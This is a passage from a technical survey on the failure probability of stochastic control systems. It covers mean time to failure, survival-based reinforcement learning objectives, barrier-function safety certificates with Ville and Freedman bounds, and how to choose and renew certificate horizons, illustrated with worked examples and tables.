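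These two objectives disagree if the repair is very dangerous. If it causes a failure 99% of the time, the MTTF after choosing the repair is only 11 steps, so running on without it gives a higher MTTF. But the repair still gives the lower long-run failure rate, because that rate describes only the machines that survive.

The MTTF can also favour a policy with a high risk of early failure. Suppose policy A fails at once half the time and otherwise lasts 2,000 hours, while policy B always lasts 900 hours. A has the higher mean, 1,000 hours, but which policy is safer depends on the length of the mission. B always completes an 800-hour mission, whereas A fails half the time. Only A can complete a 1,500-hour mission, and it does so half the time.

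### Discounting as a chance of termination

*Reinforcement learning* is a way of finding a policy by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Most of its algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With one unit of reward per step, the equation becomes

V(x) = 1 + γ maxᵤ Σ P(x′|x,u) V(x′)

The same equation would hold without discounting if an outside event ended the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. A discounted learner therefore maximises the mean time until a failure or this imaginary event, whichever comes first. The event comes after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

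At γ = 0.99, a common choice, that average is 100 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of only 0.004%. If the failure rate is constant, raising the MTTF from 10,000 steps to a million raises the discounted value from 99.0 to 100.0. This hundredfold increase in MTTF improves the controller's score by only 1%, which errors in a learned estimate could easily hide.

Discounting can also reverse a choice between policies. Policy A has a higher MTTF than policy B, but with hourly steps and γ = 0.999, A has a discounted value of 432 and B has 594. A has the higher discounted value only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 5,000 hours.

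### Exit-time control

Control theorists worked on these objectives long before the recent learning methods. In *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control*, Fleming used control theory to rederive Freidlin and Wentzell's weak-noise formulas for exit probabilities and mean exit times.

In Meerkov and Runolfsson's work on *aiming control*, the designer specifies a region and a period, then looks for a controller that keeps the system in the region for longer than that period on average, rather than for as long as possible. Kim, Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *On residence probability control*, instead controlled the probability of staying in the region, and derived conditions under which a controller can bring it arbitrarily close to one.

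A controller designed for the worst case can do badly on mean exit time. H-infinity control, a standard worst-case method, minimises the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. Meerkov and Runolfsson showed that the basic version of this method reduces the exponent in the mean exit time to zero for systems such as the flexible robot arm, where no controller can raise that exponent without limit. The resulting controller responds equally strongly at all frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies, so the effects of the noise add up to a very large variance.

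Because a high mean can hide many early failures, some researchers use a *risk-sensitive* objective. *An escape time criterion for queueing networks* (2005) studies communication networks, in which an exit could be the overflow of a queue. Its criterion penalises early exits more heavily than the ordinary mean does. The controller minimises

E[exp(−cT)]

where E is the average over runs, T is the exit time and c sets the degree of risk aversion. An immediate exit has a penalty of 1, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as T grows.

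This objective is equivalent to discounting, because

1 − E[exp(−cT)] = c ∫ exp(−ct) S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The right-hand side is the discounted time spent in the safe set, multiplied by c. Discounting therefore has the drawback of giving little weight to late failures and the advantage of giving more weight to early ones. It favours policy B because that policy never fails early.

Clark and Vinter, in *Stochastic exit time problems arising in process control*, similarly modify the expected exit time to reduce the probability of an early exit. When the noise is weak, a risk-sensitive problem of this kind becomes a game. In the game in *On the risk-sensitive escape control for diffusion processes* (2014), one player tries to maximise the mean escape time and the other to minimise it. A controller that does well in this game can withstand disturbances chosen to push the system out.

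### Rewards from survival probabilities

The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the survival probabilities at each step, but reinforcement learning normally adds rewards. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) therefore uses the logarithm of the survival probability at each step as the reward, so that the rewards sum to the logarithm of the overall survival probability.

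The sum is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Suppose one policy leads half the time to a route with a 90% chance of survival and half the time to one with a 10% chance, so 50% of its runs survive. Its average log reward is the same as for a policy with a constant 30% chance, so a learner would prefer a policy with a constant 40% chance to this one, even though fewer runs would survive.

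Yoshida tested the reward on a simulated agent in a three-by-three grid with food and poison. The agent's battery lost 1% of its charge at each step, and eating food restored 5%. The chance of surviving a step was highest at a charge of 60% and fell on either side. Eating poison halved that chance. An agent that acted at random lived a median of at most 25 steps. The learning agent lived much longer, kept its charge near 60% and ate a median of zero poisonous objects.

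This approach works only if the survival probability is above zero in every state. If a system fails as soon as it crosses a boundary, the logarithm of that probability is 0 inside the boundary and minus infinity outside. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) avoids logarithms by adding the time left to the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still safe when the time runs out, and 0 otherwise. The average reward then equals the probability of survival, and the policy can depend on the time left.

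Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, uses the risk of failure itself as the discount. The application is intensive care for sepsis, and the failure is the patient's death. If h(s,a) is the probability of death in the next hour after treatment a in state s, the best achievable probability of surviving the stay is

Q(s,a) = (1 − h(s,a)) × E[max Q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the patient's next state and the maximum is over the next treatment a′. Q is 1 when the patient leaves intensive care and 0 at death. Since 1 − h takes the place of γ, dangerous states are discounted heavily and safe ones hardly at all.

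The records covered 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died. A standard method, with a reward of +1 for release and −1 for death, gave high values even to patients close to death. In the last 24 hours before a death, the median value was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survival method separated survivors from non-survivors much more clearly. Its values therefore follow a patient's condition better, but this does not show that its treatments would save more lives, and Nanayakkara does not claim that they would.

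Survival can have the opposite meaning in this literature. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), an agent "survives" until it reaches its goal, so it tries to minimise its survival time. An agent that only minimises this time may rush to the goal and fall over when it arrives. The method therefore requires the agent to stay at the goal for several steps in a row.

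### Violations that shorten the horizon

Many safe-learning methods give an agent a budget for violations, such as a total amount of time above a speed limit. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat each violation as a chance that the run ends. If c is the size of the violation, the probability of continuing is

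α = exp(−kc)

where k sets the strictness. The method multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α:

Q(s,a) = αr(s,a) + γα E[Q(s′,a′)]

With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.2, an agent that never violates a limit has an average horizon of 100 steps. If it commits a violation of size 1 at every step, the average horizon falls to about five steps. The simulation doesn't stop after a violation, so the agent can still learn from what follows.

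Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk with little effort while staying within limits on speed, ground force and joint torque. The baseline was Effort Weight Adaptation, which repeatedly adjusts the effort penalty during training. The table gives the best score for similarity to human walking, averaged over three training runs.

| Muscles | Shortened horizon | Effort Weight Adaptation |
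|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The scores are close, but training was steadier with the shortened horizon.

They then tested whether training for survival alone would increase survival on the 22-muscle body, and it did not. The survival probability was 0.683 with the survival-only objective and 0.691 with the ordinary one, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The average size of violations was higher with the survival-only objective, at 0.111 per step compared with 0.082.

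This is probably because the ordinary objective already rewarded survival. Its reward was 1 minus effort, so the agent earned up to one unit for every step it survived. The result comes from one body and three runs per objective, and it doesn't show that 0.69 was the highest achievable probability.

The figure of 0.69 is the chance of avoiding an imaginary termination over a random period that averages about 100 steps, or 2.5 seconds of walking, not the probability of staying upright. Runs with the ordinary objective lasted an average of 922 steps out of a maximum of 1,000.

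A high survival probability doesn't guarantee a low total of violations. Once a run has probably "ended", further violations barely affect the score, so the total can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. In the CarButton driving task, a version of the method with fixed strictness either exceeded the allowed total or lost most of its reward. A budget for total violations suits quantities that accumulate, such as fuel use or exposure to a toxin.

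### Learning from one bit

An agent may receive only a signal that the run has ended in failure, with no measure of how close it came to failing. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a popular method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, misuses this signal. The method trains an agent to reach goals by treating the states it later reached as examples of success. It gives each run the same total weight regardless of its length, so a robot that reaches a goal and falls ten steps later can seem as successful as one that keeps walking for 500 steps.

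Their correction uses the *survival mass*, the probability of outlasting a random horizon drawn with discount factor γ. For a run with L steps left before failure, it is 1 − γᴸ. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.10 for ten steps and 0.99 for 500, so weighting the two runs equally overstates the short run's value relative to the long one's by a factor of about ten.

The corrected method, Safe-CRL, weights each run by its survival mass when it learns which goals are reachable. It also trains a small network to predict an action's survival mass and adds the logarithm of that prediction to the action's score. Li, Duan and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL, the uncorrected method, on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks. The table shows how much each correction contributed on four of these tasks, in average steps survived out of 1,000.

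| Task | Scaling-CRL | Weighted runs only | Survival score only | Safe-CRL (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals among obstacles | 465 | 471 | 537 | 556 |
| Humanoid reaching a goal | 114 | 146 | 397 | 413 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 261 | 292 | 694 | 726 |
| Four-legged robot among pitfalls | 381 | 411 | 723 | 788 |

Most of the improvement came from the survival score. In the main comparison, average survival time and time spent at the goal rose in all 12 tasks, but in five of them the robot reached its goal in a smaller share of runs.

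The humanoid in the table still lasted less than half of the 1,000 steps on average. These tasks were deliberately difficult, with less friction than the original versions. Safe-CRL also counts a run that reaches the time limit as having survived any longer horizon, which can make its predictions of survival too high.

### Rare failures and inactive agents

All these methods learn from failures, which become rarer as the controller improves. Milosevic and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps. At an MTTF of a million steps, that much training would contain about 100 failures. At a billion steps, there would be a 90% chance of no failures, in which case the agent would have no evidence of which actions were dangerous.

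In the sepsis records, only 0.07% of the hourly states were deaths. When training the model of h, Nanayakkara therefore oversampled states from patients who died. This gives the model more examples from those patients, but it makes death look more common than it is, so the estimated probabilities need correcting before anyone reads them as real risks.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses *importance sampling* to estimate the failure probability of a given policy. The method simulates disturbances that make failure more likely, then weights each run to correct for the change. Hoshino and Nakahira need fewer failures to learn from because they train a neural network to satisfy an equation that links the risk in neighbouring states, so information from a few failures can spread to states the agent has never visited. Both approaches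 need a usable model of the system or its disturbances.

An agent can also survive by doing nothing useful, just as a parked car rarely crashes. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that competing methods often reduced their costs by staying in safe but unproductive regions instead of finishing the task. Milosevic and colleagues note that without the limits on gait in the walking experiments, the best policy for saving effort would be not to walk.

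One remedy is a *reach-avoid* objective, which maximises the probability of reaching a target before entering an unsafe state, so an agent that stays still scores zero. Another is to count standing still as a failure. The walking bodies had a minimum speed of 1.085 metres per second as well as a maximum, so standing still was a violation and shortened the horizon.

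## Turning a failure-probability target into a controller certificate

Training can produce a controller that rarely fails, but it doesn't prove how rarely. A *certificate* is a function of the system's state used to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound holds if the function has certain properties throughout the safe set, which must be checked.

Suppose a controller has to meet aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and acts ten times a second. It takes 36,000 steps an hour, so its budget is

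10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step

In the first section's example, where the noise sets a new value of x at every step, the edge of the safe set would have to be 7.6 standard deviations from the centre.

Most systems don't fail in a single step. A robot that hits a wall has usually drifted towards it over many earlier steps, none of which could have caused a collision by itself. Designers therefore need a condition that a controller can meet at each step and that limits the risk of failure over the whole run.

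### Conditions on a barrier function

A *barrier function* h(x) is zero or positive when the state x is in the safe set and negative otherwise. It measures how much margin is left. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle.

Cosner and colleagues use two conditions on the expected value of h at the next step, given the current state:

- h is expected to fall by at most a fixed amount c, so E[h(next)] ≥ h − c.
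- h is expected to keep at least a fraction α of its value, so E[h(next)] ≥ αh.

A *safety filter* can enforce either condition while the machine runs. At each step, an ordinary controller proposes an input for the task, and the filter replaces it with the closest input that meets the condition. With α = 0.9, the robot may approach the obstacle, but its expected distance from the obstacle after one step must be at least nine-tenths of its current distance.

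### From one step to a whole run

The proof uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games. If the gambler starts with £1 and can't borrow, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, because a higher chance would make the gambler's expected money more than £1. *Ville's inequality* generalises this bound to any supermartingale that is never negative. If it starts at w, the probability that it ever exceeds a level L is at most w/L.

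To apply this to the first condition, suppose h starts at h₀ and never exceeds a maximum B. For a run of K steps, define

W(k) = B − h(x(k)) + (K − k)c

This is the margin lost so far plus an allowance of c for each step still to come. At each step, the expected loss rises by at most c and the allowance shrinks by c, so W is a supermartingale. It is never negative, because h never exceeds B. It starts at B − h₀ + cK, and if the system fails, h is negative and W exceeds B. Ville's inequality then gives

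P(failure within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀ − cK)/B

A similar argument for the second condition, with W(k) = B/α^K − h(x(k))/α^k, gives

P(failure within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K × h₀/B

The first condition also gives a lower limit on the mean exit time. While the system is safe, the expected value of h(x(k)) + ck never falls. The *optional stopping theorem* extends this to the random exit time T, so

E[h(x(T))] + c × E[T] ≥ h₀

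If a system starts with a margin of h₀ and loses at most c per step on average, its mean exit time E[T] is at least h₀/c steps, because h is negative at the exit.

This result also depends on the maximum B. Suppose h either doubles or drops to just below zero at each step, with equal probability. On average h barely falls per step, so h₀/c is very large, but the mean exit time is two steps.

### How weak the bounds can be

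With α = 0.999 and the best possible start, h₀ = B, the second bound reaches 63% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second. To prove a limit of 10⁻⁹ for one hour at that rate, 1 − α would have to be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, the same as the budget per step. If h₀ is instead 99% of B, the bound can't be below 1%, whatever the value of α.

The bound is weak because the condition permits very dangerous systems. For example, a system could stay at h = B with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise fall just past the edge of failure. It meets the condition almost exactly, and its probability of failure is the 63% that the bound gives. A real robot that meets the same condition may be far safer, but the proof gives both the same bound.

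If c were 0, the first bound would stop growing with K, and one check would cover all time. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, note that no suitable function with c = 0 exists if the safe set is bounded and the noise never vanishes. At the state where h is highest, noise can only lower h, so c must be above zero. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, reach the same conclusion for normally distributed noise. Such a certificate could prove only that the probability of staying safe forever is at least zero.

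In continuous time, a controller can keep a system safe with probability 1 if its force has no limit. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, show what this takes for an unstable system that must stay below x = 1. A push of about 1 unit is enough at the boundary without noise, but with noise the required push grows in proportion to 1/h, where h is the remaining distance to the boundary. No real motor can supply unlimited force, so designers have to accept a bound on the failure probability over a limited period.

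### A bound that uses the size of the disturbances

Ville's inequality ignores how far h can drop in one step. Cosner and colleagues use a stronger result, *Freedman's inequality*, which needs two facts about the disturbances:

- At any step, h ends up at most δ below its expected value.
- The variance of h at the next step, given the current state, is at most σ².

In return, h no longer needs a maximum. Let λ be the margin that remains after the expected losses, divided by δ. It is (h₀ − cK)/δ under the first condition and α^K × h₀/δ under the second. Let v = σ²K/δ², which measures the total variance over the run. Then

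P(failure within K steps) ≤ (v/(λ + v))^(λ + v) × exp(λ)

The table compares the two bounds for B = 10, h₀ = 5, c = 0, δ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last column gives the actual probability for one system that satisfies all the assumptions. In this system, h moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability at each step and stays put if it reaches 10.

| Steps | Ville bound | Freedman bound | Actual probability for the example |
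|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Over 100 steps, a failure would need many unlucky steps in a row, and Freedman's inequality accounts for this. Over 10,000 steps, small losses have time to add up, and the Ville bound is better. It is almost exact there because a fair walk that starts in the middle reaches the bottom first about half the time. The Freedman bound is lower for roughly the first 1,640 steps. Cosner and colleagues prove that it is lower whenever σ²K ≤ h₀δ and h₀ is at least 2.6δ below B (with c = 0), which covers the first 500 steps.

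Better information about the disturbances tightens the bound. The example never moves by more than 0.1 in one step, so δ could be 0.1 instead of 1. That cuts the Freedman bound at 100 steps from 0.003 to 0.00002, which is still about 100 times the actual probability.

Cosner and colleagues also compared their Freedman bound with a worst-case guarantee. They simulated a number that shrinks by 1% at each step and receives a random disturbance of at most 1. The worst-case method could guarantee only that the number would never fall below −100, a level it could reach only through an endless run of the largest disturbances. The Freedman bound gave useful probabilities for much smaller falls over up to 400 steps. It was still higher than the frequency of such falls in 1,000 simulated runs for each of three kinds of noise.

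Their main test was a simplified two-legged robot that had to walk around a circular obstacle. The model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum whose mass stays at a constant height, and the controller chooses where to put each foot. The barrier function was the distance to the obstacle, which has no maximum, so the Ville bound didn't apply. They ran 5,000 simulated trials at three steps a second for different disturbance sizes and values of α, and found that their bound worsened gradually as the disturbances grew. Five thousand trials are too few to check a probability near 10⁻⁹, and the trials used the same simplified model as the proof.

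The formula gives a higher bound for a longer walk. Cosner and colleagues derive δ = 5d/3 and σ² = d²/2 for this robot, where d is the largest disturbance. Suppose d is 5 cm, the robot starts one metre from the obstacle, and α = 1, so the robot's expected distance from the obstacle never decreases. The bound on the failure probability is then 0.02% for ten seconds of walking and 80% for ten minutes.

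### Choosing a better function

Neither bound accounts for the controller pulling the system back to the centre, because the two conditions limit only the expected loss of margin. A designer can include this effect by choosing a different h. Many functions are positive on the same safe set and negative outside it, and some give much tighter bounds than others.

The linear system from the section on exit times shows how large the difference can be. Its state x feels a pull towards zero and has a long-run standard deviation s, and the boundary is at a = 6s. In continuous time, c is the fastest expected rate at which h falls. An obvious choice is

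h(x) = 1 − x²/a²

This function falls fastest at the centre. For a system that starts there, it gives a lower bound of 18 relaxation times on the mean exit time, while the exact mean is 14.1 million relaxation times.

The quadratic function does badly because it counts every small displacement as a loss of margin, although the system recovers from nearly all of them. A better function stays almost flat in the middle and drops steeply near the boundary:

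h(x) = 1 − (exp(0.43x²/s²) − 1)/(exp(0.43a²/s²) − 1)

This function is still above 0.99 at a distance of 5s from the centre. With it, one can prove a mean exit time of 2.4 million relaxation times, which is within a factor of six of the true value. The table also shows the safe-set width needed to prove a mean exit time of a billion hours if the relaxation time is one second.

| Method | Mean exit time at a = 6s, in relaxation times | Margin needed for a billion hours |
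|---|---|---|
| Quadratic h | At least 18 | 2.7 million standard deviations |
| Exponential h | At least 2.4 million | 8.3 standard deviations |
| Exact calculation | 14.1 million | 7.84 standard deviations |

In this example, the exponential function proves aviation's limit with only 6% more margin than the system needs. The best function is the mean exit time itself, though a designer who knew it wouldn't need a certificate. It falls by exactly one per step on average, so c = 1 and the bound h₀/c is exact.

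### Searching for the function and the controller

For most systems nobody can guess a good function, so a computer has to search for one. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, search among polynomials. They work with a risk score r(x), which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. In continuous time, they require that

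expected rate of change of r ≤ −ar + b

Here, a is the rate at which the controller removes risk and b is the rate at which noise adds it. If b is no larger than a, the probability of failure within time T is at most 1 − (1 − r₀)exp(−bT), where r₀ is the initial score.

These conditions must hold at infinitely many states. To check every state at once, the method tries to write each condition as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative anywhere. Standard software can solve this problem when the controller is fixed. To design the controller as well, the algorithm finds the best risk score for the current controller, then looks for a controller with small coefficients that meets a stricter value of b. It repeats these two steps until the bound reaches the target.

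In one test, a single state variable had to stay between −1 and 1 for one second with a failure probability of at most 0.30. Raising the degree of the polynomials, up to about 12, made it possible to prove this for weaker controllers. The degree doesn't affect how the machine behaves, so a designer with a poor proof uses more control effort than necessary. In a second test, on a nonlinear system with two variables, the bound on failure probability without control was between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the noise. The algorithm found controllers that reduced it to the target of 0.10.

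Santoyo and colleagues also compared proved bounds with simulations of a population model over two time steps.

| Noise level | Proved bound | Simulated frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.051 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.118 | 5 |

The proven bound was loosest at the noise level where the system was safest. If this pattern continued at lower noise, such bounds would be least informative for the very reliable systems that safety standards require.

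*k-Inductive* certificates relax the conditions themselves. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) requires a supermartingale only at every k-th step and limits how much the expected value may rise in between. A system can therefore pass even if it often loses margin in one step and regains it in the next. These certificates can use simpler functions and prove higher probabilities of safety, but the search for one sometimes fails.

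### Learned certificates

Neural networks can represent many more functions than low-degree polynomials. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train one to certify a controller that is itself a neural network. The task is to reach a target without entering an unsafe region first. If the allowed failure probability is p, the certificate V must meet three conditions:

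- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/p at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, V is expected to fall at every step at which it is below 1/p.

The system can fail only if V rises from 1 to 1/p. Since V tends to decrease, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of this is at most p.

A learner and a verifier take turns. The learner trains the network on sample states. The verifier divides the state space into small cells, checks the conditions at one point in each cell, and uses a limit on how quickly V can change to cover the rest of the cell. If a condition fails, the verifier makes the cells smaller or sends the failing states back to the learner, which adjusts both the certificate and the controller.

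This check takes a great deal of computation when the allowed failure probability is low. For p = 10⁻⁶, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a steeper function requires smaller cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate a tighter limit on its steepness.

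With these changes, they proved a success probability of 99.9999% on all four of their two-variable test systems, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Without the changes, the same procedure proved no more than 99.9% on any of the four, and less than 80% on the hardest. They also proved 99.9999% on one three-variable system, but no more than 99.99% on a simulated planar robot with three variables. On a four-variable system, they proved 99.99% in only five of ten attempts, each with up to 90 minutes of computing.

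The number of state variables is a bigger obstacle than the target probability. For p = 10⁻⁹, the logarithm would have to rise to 20.7, only 1.5 times as far as for p = 10⁻⁶. But each extra variable multiplies the number of cells, as it does in the Markov chain models of walking robots.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) tries to avoid the separate check, which it identifies as the limit on scale. It calculates bounds on the certificate's conditions over whole regions and builds them into the training. The controller and certificate are trained together, for continuous-time systems.

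### Loose proofs and real risk

Some certificates already prove that failure probabilities are far below 10⁻⁹, but only for very simple systems. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analyses short programs that make random choices. Its certificates are exponential functions of the program's variables, and an algorithm finds nearly the best one of this form in under two seconds.

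One program models a race to position 100. A tortoise starts at 40 and moves one place each turn, while a hare starts at 0 and has a 50% chance each turn of jumping two places. The hare wins if it makes at least 50 jumps in 59 turns, which has a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The best exponential certificate proves an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, about six times the true probability. A cruder method from the same paper proves a much looser bound of 9 × 10⁻⁴.

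An older method gave a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a random walk, and the new certificate gives a limit below 10⁻²⁰⁷ for the same walk. The difference therefore comes entirely from the proof.

None of the certificates for controllers comes near 10⁻⁷ per hour, let alone 10⁻⁹.

| Source | System | Proved limit on failure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoyo and colleagues | Nonlinear system with two variables | 0.10 | 2 time units |
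| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot with three variables | 10⁻⁴ | One task |
| Badings and colleagues | Four systems with two variables, one with three | 10⁻⁶ | One task |
| Wang and colleagues | Tortoise and hare program | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | One run |

Converting a limit per task into a limit per hour requires knowing how long a task takes. At ten seconds per task, a controller would perform 360 tasks an hour, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ per task would allow 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. At the same per-task limit, each task would have to last 1,000 hours to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour. The conversion also requires every task to begin in a state that the certificate covers. Whether a designer can extend a bound beyond its original period is a separate problem.

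These results don't show that the controllers are dangerous. The actual risk may be anywhere below the proved bound, so a controller with a bound of 10⁻⁴ may be safer than one with a bound of 10⁻⁶.

A loose proof understates the mean exit time, but a wrong model can make the certificate overstate it. If an engineer underestimates the noise in the linear system, so that a supposed margin of six standard deviations is really five, the exponential function certifies a mean exit time of at least 2.4 million relaxation times. That is 34 times the true mean, even though every step of the proof is correct.

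## Choosing and renewing the horizon of a certificate

A certificate's horizon is the period for which its bound holds. Designers have to choose one because most bounds on the probability of failure approach 1 as the period gets longer. Suppose the method of Santoyo and colleagues gives a starting risk score of r₀ = 0.001 and a noise term of b = 10⁻⁴ per hour. Their bound, 1 − (1 − r₀)exp(−bT), is then 0.11% for one hour, 1.1% for 100 hours and 63% for 10,000 hours. The 10,000-hour bound is too weak to be useful, and the one-hour bound covers only the first hour.

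Dividing a long period into short ones doesn't help by itself. The starting score counts in full for each certificate, so 100 consecutive one-hour certificates give a bound of 10.4%, compared with 1.1% for a single 100-hour certificate. Renewal is worthwhile only if it brings something new, such as a repair, a measurement of the system's state or a better model.

### Natural horizons

| Horizon | Where it fits | What it leaves out |
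|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a safe stop | Machines that can stop at almost any moment | How often the machine has to stop |
| One mission | Deliveries, flights, surgical procedures | The total risk of many missions |
| Interval between inspections | Parts that wear or fail unnoticed | Faults that the inspection misses |
| Service life | Failures that nobody can repair | Changes to the system or its surroundings |

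A safe stop often takes only seconds, so the bound can be tight. Suppose a delivery robot has a fault that forces it to stop once every 1,000 hours, and a one in 10,000 chance of hitting something while it stops. These collisions then happen 10⁻⁷ times per hour. An aircraft cannot stop safely in flight, so its shortest useful horizon is the time it needs to land.

The natural requirement for a mission is a minimum probability of staying safe throughout. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, compare this with the common practice of limiting the risk at each step separately. To guarantee 99% safety over N steps with per-step limits, a designer must limit the probability of being unsafe at any one step to 0.01/N. For an hour-long mission at ten steps a second, that limit is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. This is stricter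 than necessary, because a robot that leaves the safe set often stays outside for many steps, and adding up the per-step probabilities counts the same failure at each of them.

A mission certificate doesn't guarantee the required chance of finishing safely from every state along the way. Wang and Gros prove that the average chance among surviving robots can't fall below the original requirement, but the chance for an individual robot can. Suppose a mission requires a 99% chance of finishing safely. Halfway through, 98% of the surviving robots are well placed and have a 99.9% chance, while a gust has pushed the other 2% close to an obstacle, where the chance is 60%. The average is still 99.1%.

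A controller that makes a new plan at each step therefore can't require every plan to have a 99% probability of success, because from some states no plan achieves it. Wang and Gros instead require each new plan to have at least a fraction γ of the remaining probability of success that the old plan would have from the same state. The old plan always meets this condition, so the controller always has a plan it can use. The probability of success for the whole mission is at least the starting probability multiplied by every γ. If the first plan has a 99.9% probability of success and a mission of 1,000 steps needs 99%, each new plan may reduce the remaining probability by about nine millionths of its value.

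### The trap in rolling guarantees

If a system always has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next day, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days, because 0.999^1000 = 0.368. Repeating the daily statement, even though it is true each time, doesn't make the system any safer over the long run. The statement describes a constant failure rate of 0.1% per day, which gives a mean time to failure of 1,000 days.

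Shorter periods make a rolling guarantee easier to misread, because the daily or hourly figure looks better. A system with a 99.9999% chance of surviving each minute has a 41% chance of failing within a year. Anyone who gives a rolling guarantee should therefore also give the probability for the system's entire time in use.

### What renewal requires

Let R be the set of starting states that a certificate covers. To join certificates for successive periods, a designer needs three things:

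- The system must be in R when each new period begins.
- The bound for each period must hold given that the system has survived so far, whatever happened earlier.
- The disturbances must still fit the model behind the certificate.

Suppose that, from any state in R, the probability of failing during period n or ending it outside R is at most εₙ. A system that starts in R then gets through the first period and returns to R with probability at least 1 − ε₁. From there, it gets through the second with probability at least 1 − ε₂, and so on. Therefore

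P(surviving N periods) ≥ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)...(1 − εₙ), with n = N in the last factor

This product is at least 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + ε_N). The periods don't have to be independent.

The condition on survival matters because it makes the limit on failures stronger. If at most 0.1% of the machines originally built fail on any day, all of them could have failed by day 1,000. If the 0.1% limit applies instead to the machines still working each day, at least about 37% will be left on average after 1,000 days.

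The risk of not returning to R can exceed the risk of failure itself. In the linear system from the section on exit times, let the boundary be six standard deviations (6s) from the centre, the relaxation time one second and each period one hour. The table shows the results when R contains all states within 3s, 4s or 5s of the centre.

| R reaches to | Failure within the hour, from the worst start | Outside R at the end | Total, ε | Bound on failure over 1,000 hours |
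|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 0.026% | 0.27% | 0.30% | 95% |
| 4s | 0.033% | 0.006% | 0.039% | 32% |
| 5s | 0.52% | 0.00006% | 0.52% | 99.5% |

The actual probability of failure over 1,000 hours is 22%. A small R is hard to return to, and a large one includes states from which the system may fail almost immediately. If the machine can wait a few seconds before renewing, it will usually drift back into R, so most missed renewals cause only a short delay, during which the machine needs a separate guarantee.

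### Shrinking risk budgets

With the same ε in every period, the accumulated bound on failure always approaches 1. To keep the lifetime risk below a fixed ε, the allowance must shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. One such schedule allows

εₙ = 6ε/(π²n²)

in period n. The sum of 1/n² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so the allowances add up to exactly ε. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, discuss this schedule and several others. The table applies four of them to a total risk of 1%.

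| Day | Equal shares for 1,000 days | Proportional to 1/n, for 1,000 days | ε/(n(n+1)), no end date | 6ε/(π²n²), no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

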